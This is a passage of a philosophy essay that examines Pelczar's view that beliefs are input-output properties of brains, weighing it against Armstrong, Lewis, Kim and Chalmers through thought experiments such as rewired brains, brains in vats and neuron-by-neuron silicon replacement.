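A controller's I/O properties are part of its wiring in roughly this sense. Any controller wired as A is will switch on the output when exactly one input is on, but a controller with different wiring could do this too. If controller A had kept its I/O properties but had B's wiring, the output unit would still have come on. So the I/O properties screen off the wiring and, by the principle, are the better candidate for the cause. Yablo similarly defends the causal role of pain by arguing that someone in pain would still have winced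 if a different brain state had underlain the pain.

This is probably the best defence of C2, although Pelczar does not use it. But the same reasoning also works against him. Suppose the engineer reverses both the controller's output and its connection to the motor. The controller's I/O properties are now different, but the robot moves exactly as before. Its movement required only that the robot as a whole be disposed to move when light reached just one sensor. So the robot's bodily disposition screens off the combination of the controller's I/O properties and its connection to the motor. If beliefs are whatever best fits the behaviour they cause, they should be dispositions of the body, which is behaviourism. Pelczar rejects behaviourism because a completely paralysed person can still have beliefs.

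Dispositions also fit their effects suspiciously easily, since we define them by those effects. If someone asks why a sleeping pill works, the answer "because it tends to put people to sleep" includes no unnecessary detail, but they would still want to know about the chemistry.

The principle might also favour something more general than any particular input-output property. Yablo borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of a cat that jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. Many different bodily states could count as wanting this, and Quine doubts that any manageable anatomical description would cover them all. Yablo adds that he gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris, and that he might think of himself as being there in too many ways to list by describing only what is inside him.

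A belief may screen off a person's particular I/O properties, just as those properties screen off the wiring. Two people who believe that voles are mammals might respond differently to the same sounds because one speaks only English and the other only French. If either had held the belief with the other's I/O properties, they would still have put voles in the right museum case. Pelczar accepts that I/O properties can be more or less general, and could say that both people share a very general one. But he would have to say what it is without just calling it the property that people with this belief have in common.

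Some philosophers also doubt that causes have to be proportional to their effects. McDonnell, in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, argues that nobody should rely on this requirement to show that mental properties are causes. *Crimson Brain, Red Mind* (2008) objects more narrowly to Yablo's comparison of mental properties with colours and physical properties with their shades. Different shades of a colour exclude one another, and it argues that physical properties are not related to mental ones in this way. Yablo's broader notion of a part might survive this objection.

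A cause can be more specific than its effect requires. If someone dies after swallowing cyanide, the cyanide killed them, even though another poison would have done the same. Similarly, wiring and I/O properties might both cause behaviour. According to C2, the primary cause is a surface feature, but this is hard to establish without already having decided which explanation of behaviour is right.

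### The evolutionary argument

Pelczar's other argument starts from the idea that brains evolved to think, just as lungs evolved to breathe and wings evolved to produce lift:

- **E1.** The primary evolved properties of human brains are cognitive properties.
- **E2.** The primary evolved properties of human brains are those by which brains give bodies advantageous dispositions to behave.
- **E3.** So people's cognitive properties are the properties by which their brains do this.
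- **E4.** The properties by which brains do this are their I/O properties.
- **E5.** So people's cognitive properties are I/O properties of their brains.

Pelczar supports E2 by arguing that the genes that build brains spread mainly because those brains make bodies behave in useful ways. Brains also need to be durable and not use too much energy, but so do other organs, so these needs don't explain what is distinctive about brains. If they were what mattered most, he says, life would never have evolved beyond hardy microbes. Brains have other jobs, such as controlling breathing and body temperature, and Pelczar is willing to restrict both premises to exclude these.

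He defends E4 by imagining a brain with different wiring but the same input-output properties. This brain would give the body the same behavioural dispositions, so he concludes that wiring affects behaviour only by affecting input-output properties.

E3 follows from the first two premises only if E1 means that the cognitive properties and the primary evolved properties are the same. If a country's main exports are fruits and all grow in the south, then some fruits grow in the south, but not necessarily all. Similarly, if E1 meant only that the primary evolved properties are cognitive, there could be other cognitive properties that aren't I/O properties.

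The belief that voles are mammals might be one of these. Natural selection gave people the ability to learn such things, not the belief itself, and Pelczar's own examples of what it favoured are general traits such as intelligence, memory and planning. Those traits may be I/O properties, but it would take a further argument to show that each belief is one too, since an intelligent brain might produce its useful responses by forming beliefs deep in its wiring.

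### What hearts evolved to do

E1 and E2 also assume that we can pick out what natural selection favoured a brain for. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this idea in 1984 with a toy that sorts balls. Only the smallest balls can fall through the holes to the bottom, and all the smallest balls happen to be green. The balls at the bottom are therefore green, but the toy selects them for their size, not their colour, since a small red ball would fall through and a large green one wouldn't.

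Wiring and I/O properties are harder to separate. A brain with different wiring but the same I/O properties would serve an animal equally well, if it needed no more resources to build and run. But an intact brain's I/O properties can't change unless its wiring does. The wiring produces the I/O properties, so it isn't incidental like the green colour. Natural selection favoured both, and favoured the wiring largely because of the I/O properties it produced. Pelczar accepts this, so he claims only that I/O properties are the *primary* ones.

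The heart shows why this may not be enough. Hearts circulate blood by beating, and natural selection favoured beating because it circulates blood. Some patients with heart failure have an implanted pump with a spinning rotor, which moves blood so steadily that they may have no pulse anyone can feel. The pump circulates blood but does not beat. In effect, Pelczar thinks that believing is like circulating blood, so that anything with the right effects does it. Mainstream functionalists can say that believing is like beating, which is one way of producing those effects. Knowing that hearts evolved mainly because they circulate blood doesn't tell us which of the two believing resembles.

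Pelczar concedes most of this. He says the argument doesn't rule out the view that cognition has as much to do with how brains do their main job as with the fact that they do it. But he thinks anyone who holds this view must justify requiring a particular kind of wiring, and that none of the reasons people have given, mostly in discussions of Blockheads, is good enough. This puts all the burden of proof on one side. If evolution doesn't tell us whether believing is like circulating or like beating, each side needs some other reason for its answer.

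"Primary" is also less clear than it looks. In *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* (1995), Karen Neander imagines a trait that changes the structure of an antelope's haemoglobin so that its blood takes up more oxygen. This lets the antelope live on higher ground, which helps it survive and reproduce. Neander thinks selection favoured the trait for all of these effects, because the trait produced each one by producing the one before. In describing the trait's function, she gives priority to the effects nearest the trait, since the later effects also depend on the rest of the animal.

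Treating the whole brain as one part of an animal helps Pelczar, because a brain affects the rest of the animal through its output surface. But parts of the brain also have their own functions. The hippocampus, for example, helps to form memories, and it affects other parts of the brain long before anything reaches the motor neurons. On Neander's approach, we would describe its function by those nearer effects, which are part of the internal wiring. Pelczar says natural selection favoured memory, among other traits, but if memory belongs to parts like the hippocampus, it isn't obviously an I/O property.

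Someone could also accept that biological function explains what beliefs are but reject both the surface view and mainstream functionalism. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan argues that a thing's function depends on its history. A heart's function is to pump blood because the pumping done by earlier hearts helps explain why hearts exist today. A heart too diseased to pump still has this function. Millikan applies the idea to the mind and accepts that an exact copy of a person formed by accident would have no beliefs, because it would have no evolutionary history.

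Pelczar would say that the copy believes everything the person does, since its brain has the same input-output properties. He can appeal to evolution without agreeing with Millikan. A scientist might discover what lungs do by studying their evolution, and then recognise an artificial lung that has no such history. But a theory like Millikan's gives evolution a much larger role in explaining belief, which makes it harder to hold that what a brain is like now settles what its owner believes.

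### Beliefs as states of the whole brain

Pelczar's fallback position is that a belief could be a state of the whole brain, as long as its input-output properties are what make it that belief. In the same way, a banknote is a piece of paper or plastic, but what makes it money is how people use it.

Identifying beliefs with states of the whole brain answers the objection that dispositions can't cause anything. Such states include the signals and connections that move a person's hand, so they can cause behaviour even if input-output dispositions can't. This view also removes the difficulty about motor neurons, since beliefs are no longer confined to the surface.

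But the causal argument doesn't support this position. If states of the whole brain cause behaviour, C1 suggests that those states are beliefs, but it doesn't follow that their I/O properties alone make them beliefs. Mainstream functionalists can say that such a state is a belief partly because of how it affects other states inside the brain. Similarly, a page of arithmetic is a calculation partly because each line follows from the one before, not just because it starts with a question and ends with the right answer.

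The two sides could then agree that human beliefs are states of the whole brain, and on how those states cause people to act. They would still disagree about whether a robot with a person's I/O properties but different wiring must have that person's beliefs. Pelczar says that, for practical purposes, it doesn't matter which states an I/O functionalist identifies with beliefs, because the answer about the robot is the same.

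## Which surface features could beliefs be?

Even if beliefs are input-output (I/O) properties of brains, a brain has many such properties, and philosophers disagree about which ones are beliefs. Pelczar compares four theories, mainly by asking what each implies about three cases. The first is a completely paralysed person, and the second is a brain kept alive in a vat without a body. In the third, surgeons rewire the connections between the brain and body of a sane man called Joe. His brain hasn't changed, but its signals now reach the wrong muscles, so he is disposed to behave like someone insane.

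Pelczar thinks a theory should imply that the paralysed person still has beliefs, that the brain in the vat has whatever beliefs an exactly similar brain would have in a body, and that Joe is still sane. The claim about Joe is plausible only just after the operation. Once he tries to wave and finds himself kicking, his brain will receive surprising signals, and he will form new beliefs about what has happened to him.

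### What a brain does and what it could do

According to neo-behaviourist functionalism, the belief that voles are mammals is whatever brain state actually gives a person's body the dispositions that people take as evidence of that belief. The theory has the same implications as behaviourism in all three cases. It implies that a paralysed person has no beliefs, because they have no bodily dispositions for a brain state to sustain. It implies the same about the brain in the vat. Joe's brain now sustains the dispositions of an insane person, so under this theory he counts as insane. Pelczar doesn't know of anyone who has held this theory.

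Armstrong's theory is less strict. In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), he describes mental states as states "apt for the bringing about of behaviour of a certain sort". Pelczar takes this to mean that a belief needs only the power to sustain the right dispositions. The paralysed person's brain and the brain in the vat both have this power, since either would produce ordinary behaviour if connected to a working body.

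Brains have too many powers of this kind. The operation shows that Joe's brain can make a body behave insanely, and it already had this power before the operation. Any brain could produce all sorts of behaviour if surgeons connected it in the right way. So Armstrong's theory seems to imply that everyone has countless extra beliefs and desires, matching all the ways their bodies might have behaved.

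This takes "power" in a very broad sense. A house key would open the neighbours' front door if a locksmith changed their lock, but hardly anyone would say that it has the power to open their door. Armstrong could say that a brain state is apt to cause only the behaviour it would cause through the usual connections. Pelczar notes that Armstrong mentions a state's effects "in normal circumstances" when he explains what it is to have a purpose. But Armstrong would then have to explain which connections are the usual ones, and Joe's body no longer shows which they are.

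### The madman and the Martian

Lewis's solution is to look at other members of the person's population. He developed it for pain in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), which describes two imaginary beings. The madman is a human whose pain has strange causes and effects. He gets it from moderate exercise on an empty stomach, and it makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers. He doesn't want to be rid of it. The Martian reacts to injury as humans do, but his body works by hydraulics, and when he is in pain, small cavities in his feet inflate.

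Lewis thought that a good theory should allow both the madman and the Martian to be in pain. A simple identity theory allows for the madman, who is in the same brain state as other humans in pain, but not for the Martian. A simple functionalist theory allows for the Martian, whose state plays the usual role of pain, but not for the madman. In Lewis's combined theory, a state is pain *for a population* if it usually plays the role of pain in members of that population, and someone is in pain if they are in the state that is pain for their population.

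Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, applies this idea to belief and desire, using the example of a mass-produced calculator. A Texas Instruments 58C stores the number 6099241494 in register 17 when it is in a certain hardware state. The state counts as storing that number because of what it does in calculators of that model. Lewis thinks a faulty calculator in which the state doesn't do its usual job still has the number in register 17 whenever it is in that state. Similarly, a man might believe he is a fool even though the belief has none of its usual effects on him, because he is in the state that usually plays the role of that belief in other people.

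On this theory, the paralysed person has beliefs because their brain is in states that sustain the right dispositions in most humans. The brain in the vat also has beliefs, if its population is the human species. Joe is sane after the operation because his brain is still in the states that usually make people behave sanely. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) allows for an incurable paralytic with a rich mental life, and even for a madman whose mental states have haywire causes and effects. But he thinks that if someone's states constantly break the rules of everyday psychology, at some point those states no longer deserve to be called beliefs or desires. He doesn't think our use of these words fixes exactly where that point is.

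### Choosing a population

Everyone belongs to many populations. Joe is a human, a mammal, and one of the people whose brains surgeons have rewired. Lewis gave four criteria that count in favour of choosing a population: it is the human one (since "pain" is a human word), it includes the individual in question, the individual is not exceptional in it, and it is a natural kind, such as a species.

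These criteria work well for the madman and the Martian, but not so clearly for a mad Martian, whose feet inflate for odd reasons and with odd results. Lewis wanted to say that he is in pain because his feet are inflated. Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, points out that if the criteria count equally, three populations are tied:

| Population | Human? | Includes him? | He is unexceptional in it? | Natural kind? |
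|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martians | no | yes | no | yes |
| Humans | yes | no | no | yes |
| Mad Martians | no | yes | yes | no |

Giving less weight to the "human" and "unexceptional" criteria would break the tie, but Alward thinks this leads to a contradiction. Suppose humans belong to a wider group of species, and the human madman's state plays the same causal role in most of that group as it does in him. For humanity to be his population, "human" has to count for more than "unexceptional". Suppose also that a robot belongs to a series of similar robots, which are not a natural kind. For the series to be its population instead of humanity, "unexceptional" has to count for more than "human".

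Alward concludes that the theory may be unsalvageable, but the contradiction arises only if "includes him" and "natural kind" have equal weight. Suppose a population scores six points for including the individual, three for being a natural kind, two for being human and one for the individual being unexceptional in it. The robot series then beats humanity seven to five, humanity beats the wider group eleven to ten, and the mad Martian belongs with other Martians. But no choice of weights can solve every problem. If the mad Martian's species belonged to a wider natural group in which most members were like him, that group would meet both criteria his species meets and one more, so it would outscore his species under any weights.

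In the *Postscripts*, Lewis accepts that there may be no definite answer about what someone believes when several populations meet the criteria equally well but give different results.

### Someone with no population

Pelczar's more basic objection is that what someone believes shouldn't depend on anyone else. He imagines atoms coming together by chance to form a person with a brain exactly like his. This duplicate's brain is connected to his body differently, as Joe's is, so he is disposed to talk and act as though voles were lizards. The duplicate is the only member of his population, so whatever his brain states do in him is what they normally do. Lewis's theory therefore implies that the duplicate believes voles are lizards, although Pelczar, with an identical brain, believes they are mammals.

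If the accidental person were paralysed, his brain states wouldn't sustain any dispositions in any member of his population, so he would have no beliefs. Pelczar thinks that anyone willing to accept this has no good reason to reject neo-behaviourist functionalism, which implies that ordinary paralysed people have no beliefs either.

Lewis gives a partial answer in the *Postscripts*, where he says the best interpretation of a person's states has to fit both how members of their kind actually are and how some of them might have been. The paralysed man might have been able to move, and if he had been, his brain states would have produced ordinary behaviour, so he can have beliefs. This helps less with the person who acts as though voles were lizards. His brain might have had the usual human connections instead of its actual ones, but nothing about him makes either set the normal one.

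Pelczar also imagines a species in which the brain state that plays the role of belief in half the members plays the role of desire in the other half. Which half someone belongs to depends on their genes, but children don't always take after their parents. No state normally plays the role of belief in this species, so Lewis's theory seems to imply that none of its members definitely has beliefs. Lewis could treat each half as a separate population. He even allows that humans might turn out to differ so much that a person's kind includes only that person, as they are and as they might have been.

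Lewis admits that his theory is a compromise. It seems possible for a belief or a pain to sometimes lack its usual causes and effects. It also seems that someone's mental states depend only on what is going on inside that person. He can't find an acceptable theory that fully respects both intuitions, so he says that the state is inside the person but that what makes it a belief or a pain depends partly on other people.

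It is easier to accept that a person's beliefs depend partly on what happens in other people than that their pain does. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, denies that his theory leaves out how pain feels, so his theory implies that whether the madman feels pain depends partly on what happens in other people. But a calculator's hardware state stores a particular number only because of how calculators of that model work, and a brain state might be a particular belief for a similar reason.

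### Perimetric functionalism

Pelczar tries to respect both intuitions with his own theory, perimetric functionalism. He identifies beliefs with I/O properties that a brain has intrinsically, meaning it could have them even if nothing else existed.

He calls these the brain's perimetric properties. The surface doesn't have to consist of neurons, since tiny artificial devices that did the same jobs as sensory and motor neurons would also count. Pelczar writes the surface's dispositions as conditional probabilities:

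> Pr(the output surface is in state O a moment from now | the brain survives and its input surface is now in state I) = x

Here x is a suitably high number, and the vertical line means "given that". To specify O, a scientist could list which motor neurons are firing, without mentioning any muscles. Joe's operation changes which muscles his motor neurons control, but not how likely those neurons are to fire, given what his sensory neurons are doing. So his beliefs stay the same. A paralysed person, a brain in a vat and a brain that formed by chance each has the same beliefs as anyone whose brain is intrinsically the same.

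The table compares the four theories, taking "power" in Armstrong's theory as broadly as Pelczar does. In each case, the brain is just like that of a sane person who believes that voles are mammals.

| Case | Neo-behaviourist | Armstrong | Lewis | Perimetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysed person | no beliefs | ordinary beliefs and countless others | ordinary beliefs | ordinary beliefs |
| Brain in a vat | no beliefs | ordinary beliefs and countless others | ordinary beliefs, if its population is human | ordinary beliefs |
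| Joe after the operation | insane | both sane and insane states, as before the operation | sane | sane |
| Accidental person, paralysed | no beliefs | ordinary beliefs and countless others | no beliefs, unless we count how he might have been | ordinary beliefs |
| Accidental person, connected like Joe | believes voles are lizards | believes both | believes voles are lizards, or no definite answer | believes voles are mammals |

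Perimetric functionalism gives the answers Pelczar wants in every row, but only if a brain's surface is intrinsic to it. Suppose scientists wired a camera to neurons deep inside the brain in the vat. Those neurons would then receive signals directly from outside. If that made them part of the input surface, the brain's I/O properties would depend on its connections. If not, something other than receiving outside signals must make the original sensory neurons the input surface. Pelczar's comparison with a radio's antenna doesn't help, because a metal rod is an antenna only if someone made it to receive signals or people use it that way, and neither fact is intrinsic to the rod.

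Pelczar admits that his theory also has no obvious explanation of why a certain brain state is a belief. Lewis can answer that the state normally makes members of the population behave as believers do. Pelczar thinks we have to start with our own beliefs, find out which perimetric properties go with them, and attribute the same beliefs to anything with the same properties and similar beliefs to anything with similar ones. This method might not help explorers who found an abandoned spacecraft full of living alien brains in vats, quite unlike any known brain. They might have good reason to think that the brains had beliefs, since the aliens had built a spacecraft, but they would have no way of telling what those beliefs were. Pelczar thinks this limitation is worth accepting to avoid the problems with behaviourism and with theories like Lewis's.

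### Changing a brain without changing its surface

One objection to perimetric functionalism is that a belief might change without any change in I/O properties. Suppose neuroscientists find a part of Anna's brain, X, that is in one state whenever she believes that voles are mammals and in another whenever she believes that they are not. Anna starts out believing that they are not. The scientists switch X to its other state, and at the same time change X's connections so that the switch has no effect on the rest of her brain. Her I/O properties have not changed, so perimetric functionalism implies that her belief has not changed either. But it may seem obvious that she now believes voles are mammals.

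Pelczar compares X to a wooden dowel with a magnet on the end. Twisting the dowel spins the magnet, which produces an electric field. If the magnet comes loose, twisting the dowel no longer produces a field, even though it always did before. In the same way, the state of X might have correlated with Anna's belief only because it affected the surface of her brain. Asking her wouldn't settle whether her belief had changed, since she would give the same answers either way.

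Pelczar points out that people can be wrong about their own beliefs, so Anna could be mistaken even if she seems to notice the change herself. Some racists, for example, sincerely think that they believe in racial equality. Pelczar suggests that Anna's brain might check what she believes by monitoring X, just as a car's temperature gauge shows the reading of a thermometer attached to the engine. If the thermometer comes loose, the gauge will show the wrong engine temperature.

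This suggestion doesn't fit Pelczar's theory. If Anna came to think that she believed voles were mammals, that would be a new belief about herself. According to perimetric functionalism, she can't acquire a new belief unless her I/O properties change, and they haven't. So he should say that she couldn't even seem to notice a change.

Mainstream functionalists can agree with him that Anna's belief hasn't changed, because X's new state interacts with the rest of her brain exactly as its old state did. The case is harder for Lewis. If X's new state is the one that, in most people, plays the role of believing that voles are mammals, Anna is like the faulty calculator. Lewis's theory would then imply that she has this belief, even though nothing she says or does will ever show it.

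### A brain inside another brain

Pelczar bases another objection on John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. In Pelczar's version, a body just like the actor Jackie Chan's sends signals to a device, which sends its own signals to Anna's brain. Her brain sends its output to a second device, which controls the body's muscles. Together, the two devices have the same I/O properties as the surface of Chan's brain, so the body speaks Chinese as well as he does. The objection is that perimetric functionalism seems to imply that Anna has suddenly learned Chinese, though her brain hasn't changed.

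Pelczar replies that there are now two thinkers. The first has the same beliefs as Chan, and the surface of its brain consists of the two devices. The second is Anna, whose brain is now the internal wiring of the first thinker's brain. She hasn't learned any Chinese, and she may believe that she is reading a philosophy article even though the only body involved is on a film set in Hong Kong.

This answer is consistent, but it makes it hard to say how many thinkers an ordinary head contains. The part of a normal brain inside its outermost sensory and motor neurons gets its input from those neurons and sends its output to them, much as Anna's brain does with the devices. If the outer neurons mostly pass signals on, this inner part has nearly the same I/O properties as the whole brain. Pelczar's theory then seems to imply that it has nearly the same beliefs, as does the slightly smaller part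 inside it. He can't exclude these parts on the grounds that they don't control a body directly, since Anna's brain doesn't either. He could say that they all share a single mind, but he would need to explain why Anna and the other thinker don't.

### What makes a pattern about voles?

Pelczar says that Anna has the same beliefs as before, although some that were true are now false. This makes sense for beliefs about herself. Two people who each believe that they are sitting down in a way believe the same thing, and one of them may be wrong. This is harder to make sense of for beliefs about voles.

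Putnam's example of a liquid that only looks like water can be adapted to voles. Suppose a distant planet has animals that look and behave just like voles but evolved separately. Someone there, whose brain has exactly the same I/O properties as Anna's, sees one of these animals and says, "There's a vole in the barn." It seems more natural to say that this person has a true belief about the local animals than that they have the belief Anna would express with those words, which would be false because the planet has no voles. If so, two people can have the same I/O properties and different beliefs.

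Putnam later argued that a brain that had always been in a vat couldn't think about trees, because nothing would connect its thoughts to them. A brain recently removed from someone's body could still think about trees, because its past would connect it to them. Perimetric functionalism implies that if the two brains are intrinsically the same now, they have the same beliefs.

Pelczar could reject Putnam's conclusion, as some philosophers do. He could also follow Block and restrict his theory to narrow beliefs, which don't depend on a person's surroundings. Lewis takes this approach to Kripke's story about Pierre. The *Postscripts* distinguish the psychological fact, which is that Pierre believes the city he has heard of as "Londres" is pretty, from the fact that this city is London. If that city had been Bristol, he would have believed that Bristol was pretty, but his narrow belief would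 have been the same. Similarly, Anna and the person on the distant planet might both believe that the barn contains an animal of the kind they call "voles".

But even narrow beliefs are about something, and Lewis explains this partly by what usually causes a state and what it usually makes people do. Pelczar can't do the same, because these facts aren't intrinsic to a brain.

Two simple robots show why this matters. They have identical controllers, in which input unit 1 switches on output unit 1, and input unit 2 switches on output unit 2. In the first robot, input unit 1 responds to light on the left, and output unit 1 turns the robot left. In the second, input unit 1 responds to light on the right, and output unit 1 turns the robot right. Input and output units 2 handle the other side in each robot. Both robots always turn towards the light.

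Suppose two animals differ in the same way but are complex enough to have beliefs. When their brains are in the same perimetric state, the first has light on its left and turns left, and the second has light on its right and turns right. Perimetric functionalism implies that they have the same belief. If both believe that the light is on the left, the second animal is always wrong, even though it has always found the light without difficulty. If both believe that it is on the right, the first animal is always wrong. Pelczar's advice to start from a familiar case doesn't help, because the answer depends on which animal is familiar.

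His example of the divided species raises the same problem. If a single I/O property plays the role of belief in half the species and of desire in the other half, perimetric functionalism implies that both halves have the same attitude. So half of them have spent their lives behaving as though they wanted what they in fact believed, or the other way round. This is at least as hard to accept as Lewis's conclusion that there is no definite answer.

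Pelczar could say that the two animals share a less specific belief, such as that there is light on one side. But an engineer could connect the same brain to heat sensors, so that it responded to heat instead. The more ways there are to connect the brain, the less its possible owners have in common, and the harder it is to see what they share as a belief about anything.

An I/O functionalist could instead say that what a belief is about depends partly on the brain's past connections to the world. The internal wiring would still be irrelevant, and Joe would keep his old beliefs after the operation because of his history. But believing that voles are mammals would no longer be an intrinsic property of a brain, and the accidental copy of Pelczar, who has no past connection to voles, would have no beliefs about them.

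## Is the mind identical with functional features or only dependent on them?

Pelczar says that believing voles are mammals is the same thing as having certain input-output (I/O) properties. But he thinks experiences, such as the pain of a toothache, arise from a brain's I/O properties by a law of nature, much as a magnetic field arises from an electric current, and are not themselves I/O properties. Philosophers call this kind of view nonreductive, though they also use the word for a different view, which Putnam and Fodor made popular.

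### Two meanings of "nonreductive"

Putnam and Fodor argued that mental properties are not identical with physical properties, because hunger, for example, can be physically different in a dog and an octopus. In *Special Sciences* (1974), Fodor compared this with money. People pay each other with banknotes, cheques and strings of shell beads, and economists have laws about payments. Nobody could translate those laws into physics, because the physical events that count as payments have almost nothing in common. Fodor thought the same was true of the laws of psychology.

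The philosopher Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 that the same facts might be evidence against such laws. The word "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so a geologist who had tested only jadeite couldn't draw conclusions about all jade. If hunger is physically different in different species, there may be laws about human hunger and laws about octopus hunger, but none about hunger in general.

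A mental property that isn't identical with any physical property could still be identical with a functional one. Putnam, for example, identified pain with a functional state of the whole organism. But Chalmers (1995) defends what he calls nonreductive functionalism about experience in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. On this view, a system's functional organisation determines what it experiences, but having the experiences need not be the same as having the organisation.

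Philosophers explain this difference in terms of supervenience. Properties of one kind supervene on properties of another kind if two things can't differ in the first without also differing in the second. The strength of this claim depends on what "can't" means. The picture on a television screen supervenes *metaphysically* on the pixels, because two screens with exactly the same pixels would show the same picture in any possible world, whatever its laws of nature. The gravitational force F between two bodies supervenes only *naturally* on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them:

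> F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here G is a constant of nature. In a world with a larger G, the same bodies at the same distance would attract each other more strongly.

If a toothache is identical with some functional property, it supervenes metaphysically on functional properties, so nothing could have that property without the pain. If the toothache supervenes only naturally, a creature could have the property without the pain, but only in a world with different laws of nature.

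### Kim's exclusion argument

If mental properties aren't identical with physical ones, it is hard to see how they could affect anything. Kim developed this worry into the exclusion argument, which he set out in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). Suppose Anna believes that it is raining and reaches for her umbrella. Four claims about this seem plausible:

1. Anna's belief causes her hand to move.
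2. Having the belief is not the same as having any physical property.
3. Any physical event that has a cause has a physical cause that is enough to produce it.
4. Events don't regularly have two separate causes, each of which would have been enough.

The third claim implies that something physical in Anna's brain is enough to move her hand, and the second implies that this physical cause isn't her belief. So her belief is either an extra cause, which the fourth claim rules out, or not a cause at all, which contradicts the first. Kim thought that anyone who wants to say that beliefs cause behaviour should give up the second claim.

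The main reply is that the fourth claim applies only to independent causes. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, either shot would have killed him without the other, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if most murders happened this way. But Anna's brain couldn't have been in the same physical state, with the same connections to everything else, without her having the belief. The philosopher Karen Bennett argued in 2003 that this makes the physical cause and the belief unlike the two shots.

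This shows that there is no coincidence, but Kim could still ask what the belief contributes. Yablo answers that the belief fits its effect better than the brain state does, which will persuade only those who accept that causes should fit their effects.

Someone who thinks experience supervenes only naturally on the brain can't give the reply about the gunmen. On that view, in a world with different laws linking brains to experience, Anna's brain could have been in the same state without any toothache, and her hand would still have gone to her jaw. The pain then seems to make no difference to what she does. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), Kim argued that we can define beliefs and desires by their roles, and so reduce them to whatever plays those roles, but that we can't do this with how experiences feel. He eventually accepted that how an experience feels therefore has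 no effects of its own.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers thinks functional organisation determines experience, whatever experience turns out to be. To describe a system's functional organisation, we list its components, the states each can be in, and how the components' next states and the system's outputs depend on present states and inputs, but not what the components are made of. He requires a description detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and suggests that a neuron-by-neuron description of a brain would be enough. According to his principle of organisational invariance, two systems with the same organisation at this level of detail have exactly the same kind of experiences when they are in corresponding states.

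Some philosophers think a silicon copy of a brain would experience nothing, even if each chip did the job of one neuron. To argue against them, Chalmers imagines someone turning into such a copy. Surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that responds to the same signals in the same way. They then replace the neuron next to it, and continue until no neurons are left. The person's functional organisation and behaviour stay the same throughout.

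Suppose this happens to a man with a throbbing headache who is watching a basketball game. At first he vividly experiences the red and yellow uniforms, the noise and the pain. At the end, if the silicon copy isn't conscious, he experiences nothing. In that case, his experience either vanishes all at once or fades.

If experience vanishes all at once, replacing one neuron, or even a few of its molecules, can wipe out a whole field of experience. Chalmers finds this very implausible, since no other known law of nature involves such a sudden jump, and it would be arbitrary for the jump to come at one neuron instead of another.

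If the man's experience fades, then halfway through the operation the uniforms might look pale pink and murky brown, the shouting might sound like a distant rumble, and the headache might be only a twinge. But he would still say that the colours are bright and his head is throbbing, and he would seem to believe it. He would be thinking clearly and yet be wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers points out that this doesn't happen in familiar cases. People's experience fades as they fall asleep, but they also stop responding. Some blind people insist they can see, but their reasoning about it is impaired. Chalmers concludes that the man's experience wouldn't fade, so the silicon copy would be conscious.

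Searle imagined another outcome, in which the man realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly describing what is in front of him. Chalmers replies that the man's brain has no room for this new belief. His remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when he believed he could see, and nobody on Searle's side would say the chips have added beliefs of their own.

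Whether the man's thinking is sound is less clear. According to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Block objected in 2023 that the processes the man uses to observe his own experiences are completely misfiring. Chalmers can reply that these processes function just as they do in other people, but he then assumes that functional organisation alone determines whether they are working properly, which his opponents deny.

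Mogensen also thinks that experience might neither fade nor suddenly vanish. If loudspeakers replaced an orchestra's musicians one at a time during a symphony, the music wouldn't get any fainter, but it would gradually become unclear whether an orchestra was playing it. If an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, something similar might happen to the man at the game. Halfway through, it would be indeterminate whether he was having his original vivid experience, but he would definitely not be having a different one. He would never mistake a faint experience for a vivid one.

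This reply relies on two controversial assumptions. One is that there can be borderline cases of consciousness, in which no fact settles whether someone is experiencing anything. The other is that experience depends on large-scale patterns in the brain. If each small region produced its own part of an experience, replacing some regions would remove only their parts, and the man would again be badly wrong about his experience.

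### A switch between red and blue

A silicon copy might be conscious but have different experiences. For example, it might see blue where the original person saw red. A gradual change from red to blue wouldn't make anyone wrong about how vivid their experience was, so Chalmers uses a different argument, about "dancing qualia". Qualia are the ways experiences feel. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that a person sees red and their silicon copy sees blue. Consider the systems in between, with 10%, 20%, 30% and so on of the brain replaced. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to lead from one to the other. So two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences, although at most a tenth of their parts differ.
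2. Take one of these two systems and install the other's version of that tenth as a backup circuit, with a switch to choose which circuit controls the rest of the brain.
3. Flip the switch while this person is looking at an apple. The person is now like the neighbouring system in every way that matters, so the apple changes colour before their eyes. Flipping the switch repeatedly makes the colours dance.
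4. Both circuits have the same organisation, so the person carries on exactly as if nobody had touched the switch, and notices nothing.
5. It is extremely implausible that a rational person who was paying attention wouldn't notice. So the copy sees red too.

Chalmers admits that the argument can't rule out a shift between two very similar shades, because nobody would expect the person to notice it. It also can't rule out that experience depends on a system's speed or history, since surgeons can't substitute a circuit that runs at the wrong speed and can't change the past. He keeps the replaced part small because if it were half the brain, someone could say that the switch created a new person, who wouldn't notice any change.

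Even if both arguments succeed, they show only that experience supervenes naturally on functional organisation. Chalmers thinks dancing qualia may be logically possible. Both arguments also start from the fact that certain brains are conscious. We know this from experience, and it may not be true in every possible world.

### Pelczar's version

Pelczar adapts the second argument to show that a brain's I/O properties are enough to determine its experiences. He imagines someone called Blocky, whose brain is physically just like a normal person's, say Anna's, except that an enormous Excel workbook does the job of his visual cortex. The workbook sends the same signals to the rest of his brain as a visual cortex would. A switch can exchange the workbook for Anna's visual cortex. In slightly simplified form, the argument is:

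1. Suppose that flipping the switch could change Blocky's visual experience.
2. It couldn't change his beliefs, so he would go on believing that his experience hadn't changed.
3. But a sane, sober person couldn't be wrong about such a dramatic change.
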